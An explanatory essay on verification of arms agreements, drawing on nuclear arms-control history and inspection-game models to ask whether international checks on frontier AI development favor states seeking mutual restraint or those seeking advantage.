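# Whether verification favors parties seeking agreement or parties seeking advantage

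## What does it take to check a rival's claim?

Verification means using evidence to judge whether a party is doing what it said or agreed to do. Most verification practice comes from nuclear arms control. From the 1960s onward, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, negotiated limits on weapons that each suspected the other might build in secret, so they needed ways to check. The last of their treaties has expired with nothing to replace it (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

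The same problem has come up for artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group including Chinese and American researchers, examined how to turn broad aims for AI safety into concrete claims that another country can check.

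Arms controllers call the party being checked the host and the party checking it the inspector. Writers on AI often call them the prover and the verifier. A state usually has to play both roles at once, since it will rarely open its sites to a rival that keeps its own closed.

### From a claim to a response

To be checked, a claim must be precise enough for evidence to count for or against it. Examples are "this base holds no missiles of the banned type" and "this data center trained no model above a set size". A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to check, at least until somebody specifies what would break it. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) traces many of the early US-Soviet compliance disputes to vague or ambiguous treaty language.

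Monitoring is the collection of evidence, such as satellite photographs, seismic readings and inspectors' counts, and verification is the judgment of that evidence. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a briefing for the US Congress, divides this judgment into two steps. Analysts first sort and interpret the raw data. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence shows compliance and whether any ambiguity in it is worth worrying about. Under the US-Soviet treaties, each government made that decision about the other itself, without an outside body, and the two could argue about the results in a joint commission.

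Enforcement is the response to a finding of violation, such as a protest, sanctions or withdrawal from the treaty, and better monitoring does not provide it. A verification system can do little about a party that does not mind getting caught, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN research institute UNIDIR and the London research center VERTIC.

One dispute from the 1980s went through every stage. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred both sides from building a missile defense of their whole territory. It required large early-warning radars to be on the country's periphery, facing outward, where they could not guide interceptors against missiles flying overhead. In the early 1980s the United States detected such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from the periphery. Moscow said the radar was for space surveillance,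 which the treaty allowed, and suggested a definition of "periphery" that would include the site. US officials raised the matter in the joint commission in 1983 and published the accusation in 1984. By Podvig and Woolf's account, the radar had doubtful military value and the Soviets had picked the site for convenience. The accusation also suited the Reagan administration, which was defending a missile-defense program that the treaty did not permit. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance, but that took longer than finding the radar.

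An inspector can miss a violation, which lets a cheat continue, or raise a false alarm, which accuses a host that kept its word and can wreck a deal that was working. Treating every odd reading as suspicious reduces missed violations but increases false alarms, which can far outnumber real detections when violations are rare. Suppose an inspector screens 1,000 large industrial buildings, two of which house secret data centers, with a test that never misses a real one but wrongly flags 3 percent of the rest. The test would flag both data centers and about 30 innocent buildings.

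Negotiators have never been able to demand certainty, so the United States and the Soviet Union worked toward a standard of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence". Imperfect checking can still deter violations because a potential violator can never be sure of going undetected.

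Broader claims are also harder to check. An inspector can confirm that a declaration is correct by going to the listed places and counting, but confirming that it is complete requires establishing that nothing exists anywhere else, which no finite number of visits can fully do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, ran into this problem in Iraq, where its safeguards had concentrated on declared material at declared sites and a clandestine weapons program came to light only in 1991. When South Africa gave up its own weapons, it gave the agency much broader access, "any time, anywhere", so that inspectors could reconstruct what the program had done.

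In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the record of nuclear agreements and found no known major failure in the strongest monitoring systems, though some weaker predecessors had missed major violations. This record calls for some caution because at most a few parties are known to have attempted serious violations under the strong systems, and undiscovered violations would not be counted.

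### Three kinds of access

How much an inspector can learn depends on how much access the host allows. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment, which work from outside the host's territory and need no permission. Woolf observes that the United States and Russia would run them for ordinary intelligence even without a treaty. The first agreements relied on them alone. In the talks that led to the 1963 test ban, the two governments discussed ending all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which sensors could detect from afar. The 1972 limits on missile launchers and missile defenses also relied only on remote sensing, and in most of their treaties the two sides promised not to interfere with it, for example through deliberate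 concealment.

The host can also supply data, including lists of its weapons and bases, notice when something moves, and readings from its missile tests. These declarations give the inspector specific claims to test, because a missile found where the list shows none is itself evidence against the host's declaration.

On-site inspection puts people or instruments inside the host's territory, with the host's consent. The INF Treaty of 1987 made it a central part of US-Soviet arms control, and the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons came with a 74-page inspection protocol. Mayhew and colleagues describe several kinds of inspection. Inspectors may check a declared base at short notice, confirm that missiles have been destroyed, or keep a permanent watch on what leaves a missile factory. They may also carry out "challenge" inspections at places where the host says there is nothing to find.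 The three kinds of access work best together. For example, a satellite photographs a shed, the host's declaration lists five missiles in it, and an inspector goes inside to count them.

That inspector also sees things that have no bearing on the count, such as how the missiles are built or how the base operates. Anything an inspector learns beyond whether the host kept the rule is collateral information. Woolf similarly distinguishes the verification value of a piece of data from its intelligence value. Hosts would like to reveal only what verification requires, but they seldom can. Under the usual rule of reciprocity, which UNIDIR and VERTIC describe, a state that wants to inspect a rival closely must also accept equally close inspection. A host that reveals enough to prove its compliance may therefore give the rival a military or commercial edge, a conflict specialists call the transparency-security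 trade-off.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations over data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it produces useful output. They then run the finished model to answer requests. For the most capable systems, known as frontier models, both steps require very large quantities of specialized chips, whose processing power is called compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why compute is an attractive target for inspection. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that people can count and restrict, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

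Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses power on the scale of a small city, and its transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary. *AI data centers*, an open database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits, includes sites that went from empty land to operation in under two years.

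The largest operational data center in the United States is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which in July 2026 held roughly 770,000 chips and drew nearly 1 gigawatt. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument to measure exhaust from the data center's gas power plant, 1.5 kilometers away across the Mississippi state line. The data showed the ramp-up over time, with emissions reaching levels far higher than the permit would suggest. The measurement did not require the owner's cooperation, but it did not provide the chip count, which came from another source.

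Smaller data centers are harder to spot. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how the outward signs of a data center fade as it shrinks, measuring size in H100s.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Outward sign | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on so small a building | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
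| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers of the kind on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinguishing sign |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single open-source study, whose classifier detected every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but detection is harder when a host actively conceals its work, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. False alarms are also a problem because a steady load of 10 megawatts could just as well come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

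Sales and ownership records set a rough upper limit on how many chips a cheater could hide. Of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It identified the buildings that house just 15 percent of the total, but it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, still more than the Colossus 2 data center contains.

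None of this reveals what the chips are computing. In satellite images, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions or analyzing military intelligence. Inspecting the site in person helps far less than it does with missiles. *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Proposals for verifying AI therefore rely on instruments attached to the chips and on cryptographic methods that might let a host prove one narrow fact while keeping the rest secret.

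States might want to check compliance with a cap on the computation used in any single training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a rule requiring developers to test how far a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it on a large scale. States might also ask where the chips are, what data went into a model, or whether an army is using it. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, much as nuclear inspectors do. The first is to confirm that the declared uses of compute were what the developer said, and the second is to confirm that there were no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. Companies also have a commercial interest in verification, since a firm that accepts a costly safety rule wants its competitors to follow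 it too.

Even a perfect check on the size of AI training runs might miss the dangers people fear, since size is a proxy for harm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on large training runs because the dangers of AI are too poorly understood for anyone to write a workable ban on dangerous systems themselves.

Hosts have many secrets to protect. Model weights are the most important, since a rival that copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Developers guard their training methods, code and data for similar reasons. Governments also want to protect military and intelligence work, and in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) plan for the possibility that future rules might have to cover even that. A data center's location can also be sensitive, although Baker notes that the United States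 and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Seeking agreement, seeking advantage

Whether rivals can use any of this depends on what each wants. A party seeking agreement prefers restraint by both sides to unlimited competition, and would keep a deal that it could check. A party seeking advantage would rather gain on a restrained rival than share the restraint. These labels describe preferences in a given situation, and a government can move from one to the other as its leaders, technology or fears change. The Soviet Union later admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty, and the United States pressed its complaint about the radar while pursuing a defense that the same treaty prohibited. Inspectors cannot observe preferences directly, and both kinds of party may say they want a deal. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a violator will occasionally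 submit to checks in order to be declared compliant.

One argument is that better verification tools mostly help parties seeking agreement, because a party that means to comply can prove it and get the same assurance in return, while a party that plans to cheat gains nothing by letting inspectors look. But evidence of compliance may also show a stronger rival where to aim, what to copy or how far ahead it already is, which would help a party seeking advantage. Which party verification favors may depend on the kind of access, who controls the instruments and how evenly matched the two sides are.

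## Why would better checking help those who want restraint?

Two governments can each prefer mutual restraint to an arms race and still end up racing, because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated this with a story from Rousseau. Hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, but one who suspects that a neighbor will leave does better to chase a rabbit himself. The neighbor may be willing to cooperate but worried that another hunter will leave.

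In a stag hunt between states, the stag represents mutual disarmament, and the hunter left at his post represents a state that disarmed while its rival did not. A government that would prefer to keep a limit on missiles or AI training may still break it secretly because it fears the other side already has.

One argument is that better checking mostly helps governments that want restraint. If such a government can see what its rival is doing, it can hold back without relying on the rival's word for its security. The rival can also confirm that the government is keeping its own promise, which gives the rival a reason to hold back in return. A government that planned to sign the deal and cheat loses its expected gain, which depended on the other side holding back while it kept building. A government that never wanted a deal gains nothing from being able to prove compliance, because it would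 have to comply to get the proof.

The research organization Forethought applies similar reasoning to new AI tools in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. It believes many deals are impossible today because they are too hard to monitor. It imagines AI auditors that would read one side's confidential records, answer questions both sides had agreed on, and then delete the data. It also warns that such tools could help companies collude or a small group plot a coup, because the parties to a deal may share interests that harm everyone else.

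### The chance of getting caught

Checks can take away a cheater's gain without being perfect. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out how good they must be, using a simple model of a state under inspection. Count the value of complying as zero. Let *d* be what the state gains by cheating if nobody detects it, *b* what it loses if somebody does, and *p* the chance of detection. On average, a state that cheats can expect to gain

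d(1 − p) − bp

Complying is at least as good when this comes to zero or less, which means

p ≥ d / (b + d)

Suppose undetected cheating gains 6 and detected cheating loses 4. Then 6(1 − p) − 4p ≤ 0, so p must be at least 0.6. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the state would expect to gain 1 by cheating. With a 70 percent chance, it would expect to lose 1. The threshold rises with the prize and falls with the punishment:

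| Gain if undetected | Loss if detected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 12 | 4 | 75% |
| 60 | 4 | 94% |
| 6 | 12 | 33% |
| 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% |

The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends only on the ratio of the gain from cheating to the punishment, so doubling both leaves it at 60 percent. An inspector who misses almost two violations in three can still deter a state that has a lot to lose. But if cheating could bring an enormous gain, such as a weapon that settles the rivalry, even a very good inspectorate may fail to deter it.

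False alarms raise the threshold because they make compliance less rewarding. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state 20 percent of the time, and each accusation lowers its payoff by 3, the chance of detection in the first row has to be 66 percent. In Avenhaus's model, false alarms also hurt the inspector, so an inspector who is sure that the state is complying would rather not inspect, and a state that foresees this will cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can prevent this by credibly announcing in advance how sensitive its test will be. A detailed inspection protocol in a treaty can serve as that announcement.

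In practice, nobody can measure the prize or the punishment, so governments have to judge how much checking is enough. In early 1963, during the test ban talks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

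### Rivals who would keep a deal and rivals who would cheat

Avenhaus's formula assumes that the state would like to cheat. In the stag hunt, no player wants to cheat as long as the others cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating.

Writers on AI disagree about which game fits. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two leading powers as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives each paper's illustrative payoffs, which can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

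| What happens | Payoff to one government in *The Manhattan Trap* | Payoff to one government in Gan's game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 2.5 |
| It cheats while the rival holds back | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1.0 |
| It holds back while the rival cheats | 0 | 0.6 |

Under the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, a government should hold back if it believes there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Checks only have to raise its confidence above that low threshold, and they can do so without changing what either side wants. The paper also describes a United States that builds a superintelligence because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, which it considers just as bad. If checks on China brought the 20 percent estimate below 10, the United States would stop, even though it considered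 both outcomes as bad as before.

In Gan's game, each country would most like to advance in secret while the other pauses. Without checks, both advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, though each would get 2.5 if both paused. Undetected cheating raises a country's payoff by 0.7 over complying, while detection restarts the race and lowers it by 1.5. By Avenhaus's formula, complying is therefore the better choice when the chance of detection exceeds about 32 percent, the same figure Gan reaches by a longer derivation.

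Both countries in this game seek advantage, and each would cheat if it could get away with it. Checks can still bring them to a deal because each prefers mutual restraint to an open race. The simple version of the argument, in which checking sorts the honest from the dishonest, leaves out this benefit. Verification cannot, however, attract a government that prefers an open race to mutual restraint.

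At the 32 percent threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example costs far more than either country stands to gain from the pause. Deterrence at the lower level depends on governments weighing the odds as the model assumes. Racing also remains a stable outcome in both games, because a country that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too. Checks give the two countries a way to avoid racing, but someone still has to propose it and both have to trust it.

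### Why some deal should always be possible

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risk of secret cheating cannot fully explain why states so rarely limit their arms, since a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. In their model, one state can arm, and another can monitor it, respond with arms or war, or offer it better terms in their disputes if it does not arm. They show that if monitoring does not affect how the two would fare in a conflict, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect.

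An example with invented numbers shows why. Without a deal, a state spends 2 on new weapons and uses them to extract concessions worth 6 from its rival, which spends 1 on a response. The state ends up 4 ahead and the rival 7 behind, and the 3 they spent between them is wasted. The rival could instead offer concessions worth 5, made gradually for as long as the state does not arm. The state would gain 5 instead of 4, and the rival would lose 5 instead of 7.

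Suppose the state takes the deal and starts arming anyway. If inspectors see this at once, the rival stops its concessions and responds, and both are back where they would have been without a deal. The state has given up 5 to get 4. This holds even if the rival's response is slow and weak, because it would have been just as slow and weak without a deal. And because the state is strictly better off complying, it still won't cheat if there is a small chance that inspectors will miss the violation.

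Coe and Vaynman conclude that, with enough monitoring, two sides can make a deal without trusting each other, whether or not either has aggressive aims. This is the strongest support for the argument that better checking helps those who want restraint, but it leaves open why states rarely make such deals. Coe and Vaynman answer that inspectors usually learn things of military value.

Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, though they can miss a violation, and that monitoring costs nothing. They defend the second assumption by pointing out that inspectors are cheap next to armies and wars, which was true of nuclear inspections. In Gan's model, both countries pay for monitoring, and doubling the price in the main example rules out a pause from the first day. That price is a guess, so the example shows only that cost could matter for AI.

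### What has to be true for the argument to hold

The argument holds only if both sides gain from restraint. Detection of cheating must also come early enough for a response to matter, the response must hurt the cheater, and the host needs some assurance that nobody will use what the inspectors learn against it.

Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, writes, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." If a large enough lead in AI would bring a lasting and decisive advantage, the country in front has no incentive to join a monitoring system that warns its rival, though the country behind might welcome one. Daley sees more hope where neither side can be sure that a lead will last. Even then, he envisions a modest bargain in which each side announces its largest training runs in advance and both keep developing AI.

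In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides always have a shared interest, because arming and fighting are costly and they can split the savings from avoiding them. By the same logic, the country behind in AI could compensate the leader for not racing. But it would have to offer roughly what the leader expects to win, minus what the race would cost the leader. If the leader expects permanent dominance, it is hard to see what a rival could offer that would be worth as much to the leader and still be acceptable to the rival.

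The effect of better checking also depends on how much each side cares about its relative position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a government's security as its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by the intensity of the rivalry. The paper calls the resulting race a Prisoner's Dilemma. But by this formula alone, two equal rivals that slow down by the same amount both gain only if the multiplier is above 1. If it is exactly 1, one side's gain is the other's loss, so they have nothing to agree on. Any shared interest must then come from a danger that both governments believe threatens them, such as losing control of the AI.

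Governments sometimes fail to consider restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but not the possibility that neither would.

The risk of detection doesn't deter a party that expects to come out ahead even if it is caught, as Iklé pointed out in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He published "After Detection—What?" the following year, and Roberts returned to it in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). Iklé worried most about responses that merely restore the military balance that would have existed without the treaty. The cheater then risks nothing, and its attitude is "heads you lose, tails we're even". In Avenhaus's formula, the loss from detection is then zero, so only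 certain detection would deter cheating.

The cheating state that Coe and Vaynman describe also faces nothing worse than a return to life without a deal, but that is enough to deter it because, unlike Iklé's, it was benefiting from the deal. Ending a treaty punishes only a party that valued it. A shared interest therefore gives each side both a reason to sign and something to lose by cheating. A harsher threat is needed to deter a government that signed only in order to cheat, and according to Roberts, some governments have done that.

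Harsher threats are hard to keep up. Iklé expected the injured country to hesitate over sanctions that interfered with its other policies, and he expected people elsewhere to forget the violation. Roberts adds that when a treaty has many members, a single violation does not endanger most of them. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's cheating, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

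With AI, the threat to resume racing may also lack credibility because the race itself is so dangerous. Gan's main example uses fairly mild risks, but Gan also ran the game with numbers from the scenario behind it, in which an immediate race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At those odds, a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause, when a race is survivable enough. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests, more hopefully, that this kind of danger means a treaty would hardly need enforcing. That is right if the danger also removes the temptation to cheat, but in Gan's game a country can still gain by advancing alone.

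A system that detects every violation can still fail if it detects them too late. In another of Avenhaus's models, the gain from cheating grows until inspectors detect it. If a state gained 6 over a full year and lost 4 on detection, it would come out ahead whenever detection took longer than eight months. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the critical time as the longest delay that still serves an agreement's purpose. For AI, Daley says detection must come before the training run ends, because finding a forbidden model after its owner has trained and copied it provides "information, not a warning."

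Gan's model suggests that the time available to detect cheating may shrink during a pause even if everybody complies. The follower starts six months behind and, if it cheats on the first day, needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But both countries keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret program that begins two years into the pause therefore has far more hardware and catches up in under six months. To deter it, monitoring has to find violations about twice as fast as at the start, and the cost rises accordingly. In the main example, after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause. That point comes at about 11 months if the leader needs two months to restart its own program, and at nearly 32 months if the price of monitoring is halved.

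Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The trend is more reliable, since a cheater with more chips will catch up sooner. A pause that also stopped the growth of compute would therefore leave the time to respond unchanged.

Faster checking would help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which instruments report on compliance almost in real time. A state could still break such an agreement suddenly, but to escape a response it would have to finish something decisive very quickly, perhaps within hours. Jervis was more cautious. He argued that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a peaceful state will not later develop aggressive aims and the means to act on them. It can, however, give warning and calm present fears enough for both sides to cooperate in the meantime.

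These calculations all leave out the transparency-security trade-off. For their result, Coe and Vaynman assume there is none, and Gan's game includes the resources used for monitoring but not any loss of security. In practice, even a host that fully intends to comply may keep inspectors out because it fears what they might learn.

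## When does information gained by checking become a weapon?

Information from inspections becomes dangerous to the host once the inspecting government would gain more by using it than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal is always possible if inspections never affect how the two sides would fare in a conflict. Their full model drops this assumption, and a deal can then be impossible even when both sides would gain from restraint.

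### The full model

In the model, the host and the inspector bargain over their disputes in rounds. In each round, the inspector either offers a settlement or ends the bargaining in conflict by taking a costly action against the host, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms buildup of its own. If the inspector makes an offer, the host decides whether to allow monitoring and then whether to accept the offer, and rejecting it also leads to conflict.

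A host that accepts can still try to arm. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everybody learns of the new weapons at once. If it fails, the host can try again, but the inspector may have noticed the attempt. The chance of noticing, τ, is at least as high when the host is open as when it is closed.

Each side's prospects in a conflict depend on the host's condition when the conflict starts:

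| Condition of the host | Inspector's prospects | Host's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Has new weapons | Worst | Best |
| No new weapons, closed to monitoring | In between | In between |
| No new weapons, open to monitoring | Best | Worst |

If monitoring reveals nothing of military use, the last two rows are the same. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never helps the host in a conflict, because the host would already have published any information that would help it.

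Without a deal, the host tries to arm. It stays closed because an inspector that knew more about it could fight it more effectively or offer it worse terms. It does not stay closed to hide the arming, since the inspector already assumes the host is arming.

A deal that rewards the host for not arming lasts only if the host is not tempted to arm in secret. Let *S* be what the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict, and let *G* be how much better off the host would be with new weapons than if the inspector caught and punished it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, some deal can keep the host honest if

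[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the host's expected gain from trying to arm, minus the cost of the attempt. On the left, *S* is the largest reward the inspector can offer for compliance. The bracket is the chance that the host loses that reward, either because the attempt succeeds and becomes public or because it fails and the inspector notices. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest τ that satisfies this condition the transparency requirement.

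There is also a maximum to how much inspections can reveal, called the security requirement, because the inspector must not be tempted to turn on the host. Suppose that peace is worth 10 to the two sides together. The host could get 4 by shutting out the inspectors and arming openly, so the deal must give it at least 4, leaving at most 6 for the inspector. Suppose also that the inspector would get 4 from a conflict with a closed host. If inspections raise that figure by more than 2, no division of the 10 satisfies both sides, because the inspector would need more than 6.

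An inspector's promise not to use the information against the host would solve the problem, but the host cannot enforce such a promise. An inspector that starts out seeking agreement may therefore come to seek advantage because of what it learns, and a host that foresees this keeps inspectors out.

The state in the earlier example, which gains 6 from undetected cheating and loses 4 if caught, will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. Suppose satellites and spies provide 30 percent on their own, and each further 10 percentage points requires access that leaks 1 unit of military advantage to the inspector, who will exploit anything above 2 units. The state can then safely allow enough access to raise the chance of detection to 50 percent, which is below the 60 percent the inspector needs, so there is no deal.

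| Change to the example | Detection needed | Highest safe detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | No |
| Inspections leak half as much | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Inspections leak twice as much | 60% | 40% | No |
| Satellites and spies alone provide 40% | 60% | 60% | Just |
| Getting caught costs 6 instead of 4 | 50% | 50% | Just |
| Inspections leak half as much, but undetected cheating gains 12 | 75% | 70% | No |

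If the leak is halved, any detection level from 60 to 70 percent allows a deal. An inspector that insisted on 80 percent for extra safety would prevent one. If satellites and spies alone provided 60 percent detection, the two sides would need no inspections and the leak would not matter.

Rivals usually want to inspect each other. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, no deal with inspections is possible. A state with few secrets cannot solve this by opening its own bases, because its rival has to open up too.

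### What else is in the building

How much inspectors learn beyond whether a state is complying depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on making that material into bombs. Production is slow, hard to disguise and happens in a few large plants. Bomb-making is quick and small in scale, can pass for ordinary explosives testing, and could happen at any of many military bases. Inspectors enforcing a ban on bomb-making would have to visit those bases, where they would also see much that is unrelated to the ban.

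Coe and Vaynman interpret the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives, which critics saw as a gap. Easy access to those bases could also have given the United States targets for a later war, and Iran might have refused any deal that included it.

The risk also depends on what else the host keeps secret. Inspectors learn little new in a country where newspapers report freely and private companies own the relevant sites. In a closed country where the army owns the sites, an inspection may reveal the quality of the army's weapons, the state of the economy or divisions among the officers.

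In 1951, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) weighed what the United States and the Soviet Union would each gain and lose under a plan to count and verify each other's forces. Coe and Vaynman report that the agency expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, about which it knew little at the time. The agency expected the United States to gain more from "collateral" information, such as economic conditions, training and the quality of weapons, because Soviet society was so closed. A side therefore had more to lose from inspection if it was the more secretive one, or if it was ahead in the technology being inspected.

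Information must also be usable to become a weapon. A 1963 paper for the US arms control agency concluded that Soviet leaders mainly feared inspectors would find targets and improve America's ability to strike Soviet forces first. A list of targets is worth most to a government with enough accurate weapons to hit them all, so giving both sides the same access can be far more dangerous to the weaker one.

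### Warships, armies and aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but never armies or air forces. According to Coe and Vaynman, this was because only warships could be checked from outside. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers followed the work. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but governments considered such violations marginal. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 therefore included no inspections. They restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the limits.

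Armies and air forces could grow much faster. A country with conscription could call up many men at short notice, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Close inspection would have revealed this, as the Allies knew from supervising Germany's disarmament after the First World War. Even the French, who favored strictness toward Germany, conceded the supervision had worked.

Britain would not accept anything similar at home. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The minister in charge of the navy called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The United States also worried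 that Japan would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

Britain feared that inspection would expose its weakness to friends as well as enemies, and this fear did not depend on having forbidden weapons to hide. A country that would have kept to the limits could therefore refuse inspection for the same reason as one willing to break them.

In conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions, Coe and Vaynman found little support for the alternative explanation that governments limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons. The delegates argued over which weapons were offensive, but each country tended to describe the ones it relied on most as defensive.

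### The missile freeze and SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the two superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defenses at existing levels, with extensive on-site inspection. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials also had doubts about them, since checking warheads might reveal how American warheads worked and how they would get past defenses. They concluded that inspecting the relevant factories was against American interests, but that without it they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying.

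SALT I, a 1972 agreement with similar aims, needed no inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman credit to better satellites. The satellites could reliably photograph missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. Choosing a rule that each side could check from space helped them reach a deal.

There are other explanations. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had caught up. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, instead attribute the change to the rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet military and space programs used the same boosters and launch sites. US intelligence had found the main space facilities by 1962, but this did not show which rockets were weapons. By the early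 1970s, the military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. In a 1971 estimate, US intelligence could easily tell the two apart, which Vaynman and Volpe say had little to do with better satellites.

Both accounts fit the model, since either change would let each side see more without entering the other's territory. Satellites also had to be good enough to see the new silos. Because the Soviet arsenal caught up over the same years, comparing these two negotiations cannot show how much each change mattered.

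Other decisions from the period suggest that governments judged the risk of each inspection rather than simply rejecting inspectors on principle. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which did not threaten the secrecy of its other forces. The United States, usually the side demanding inspections, opposed stronger checks on biological weapons in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefense work, even though it had just discovered an enormous Soviet program.

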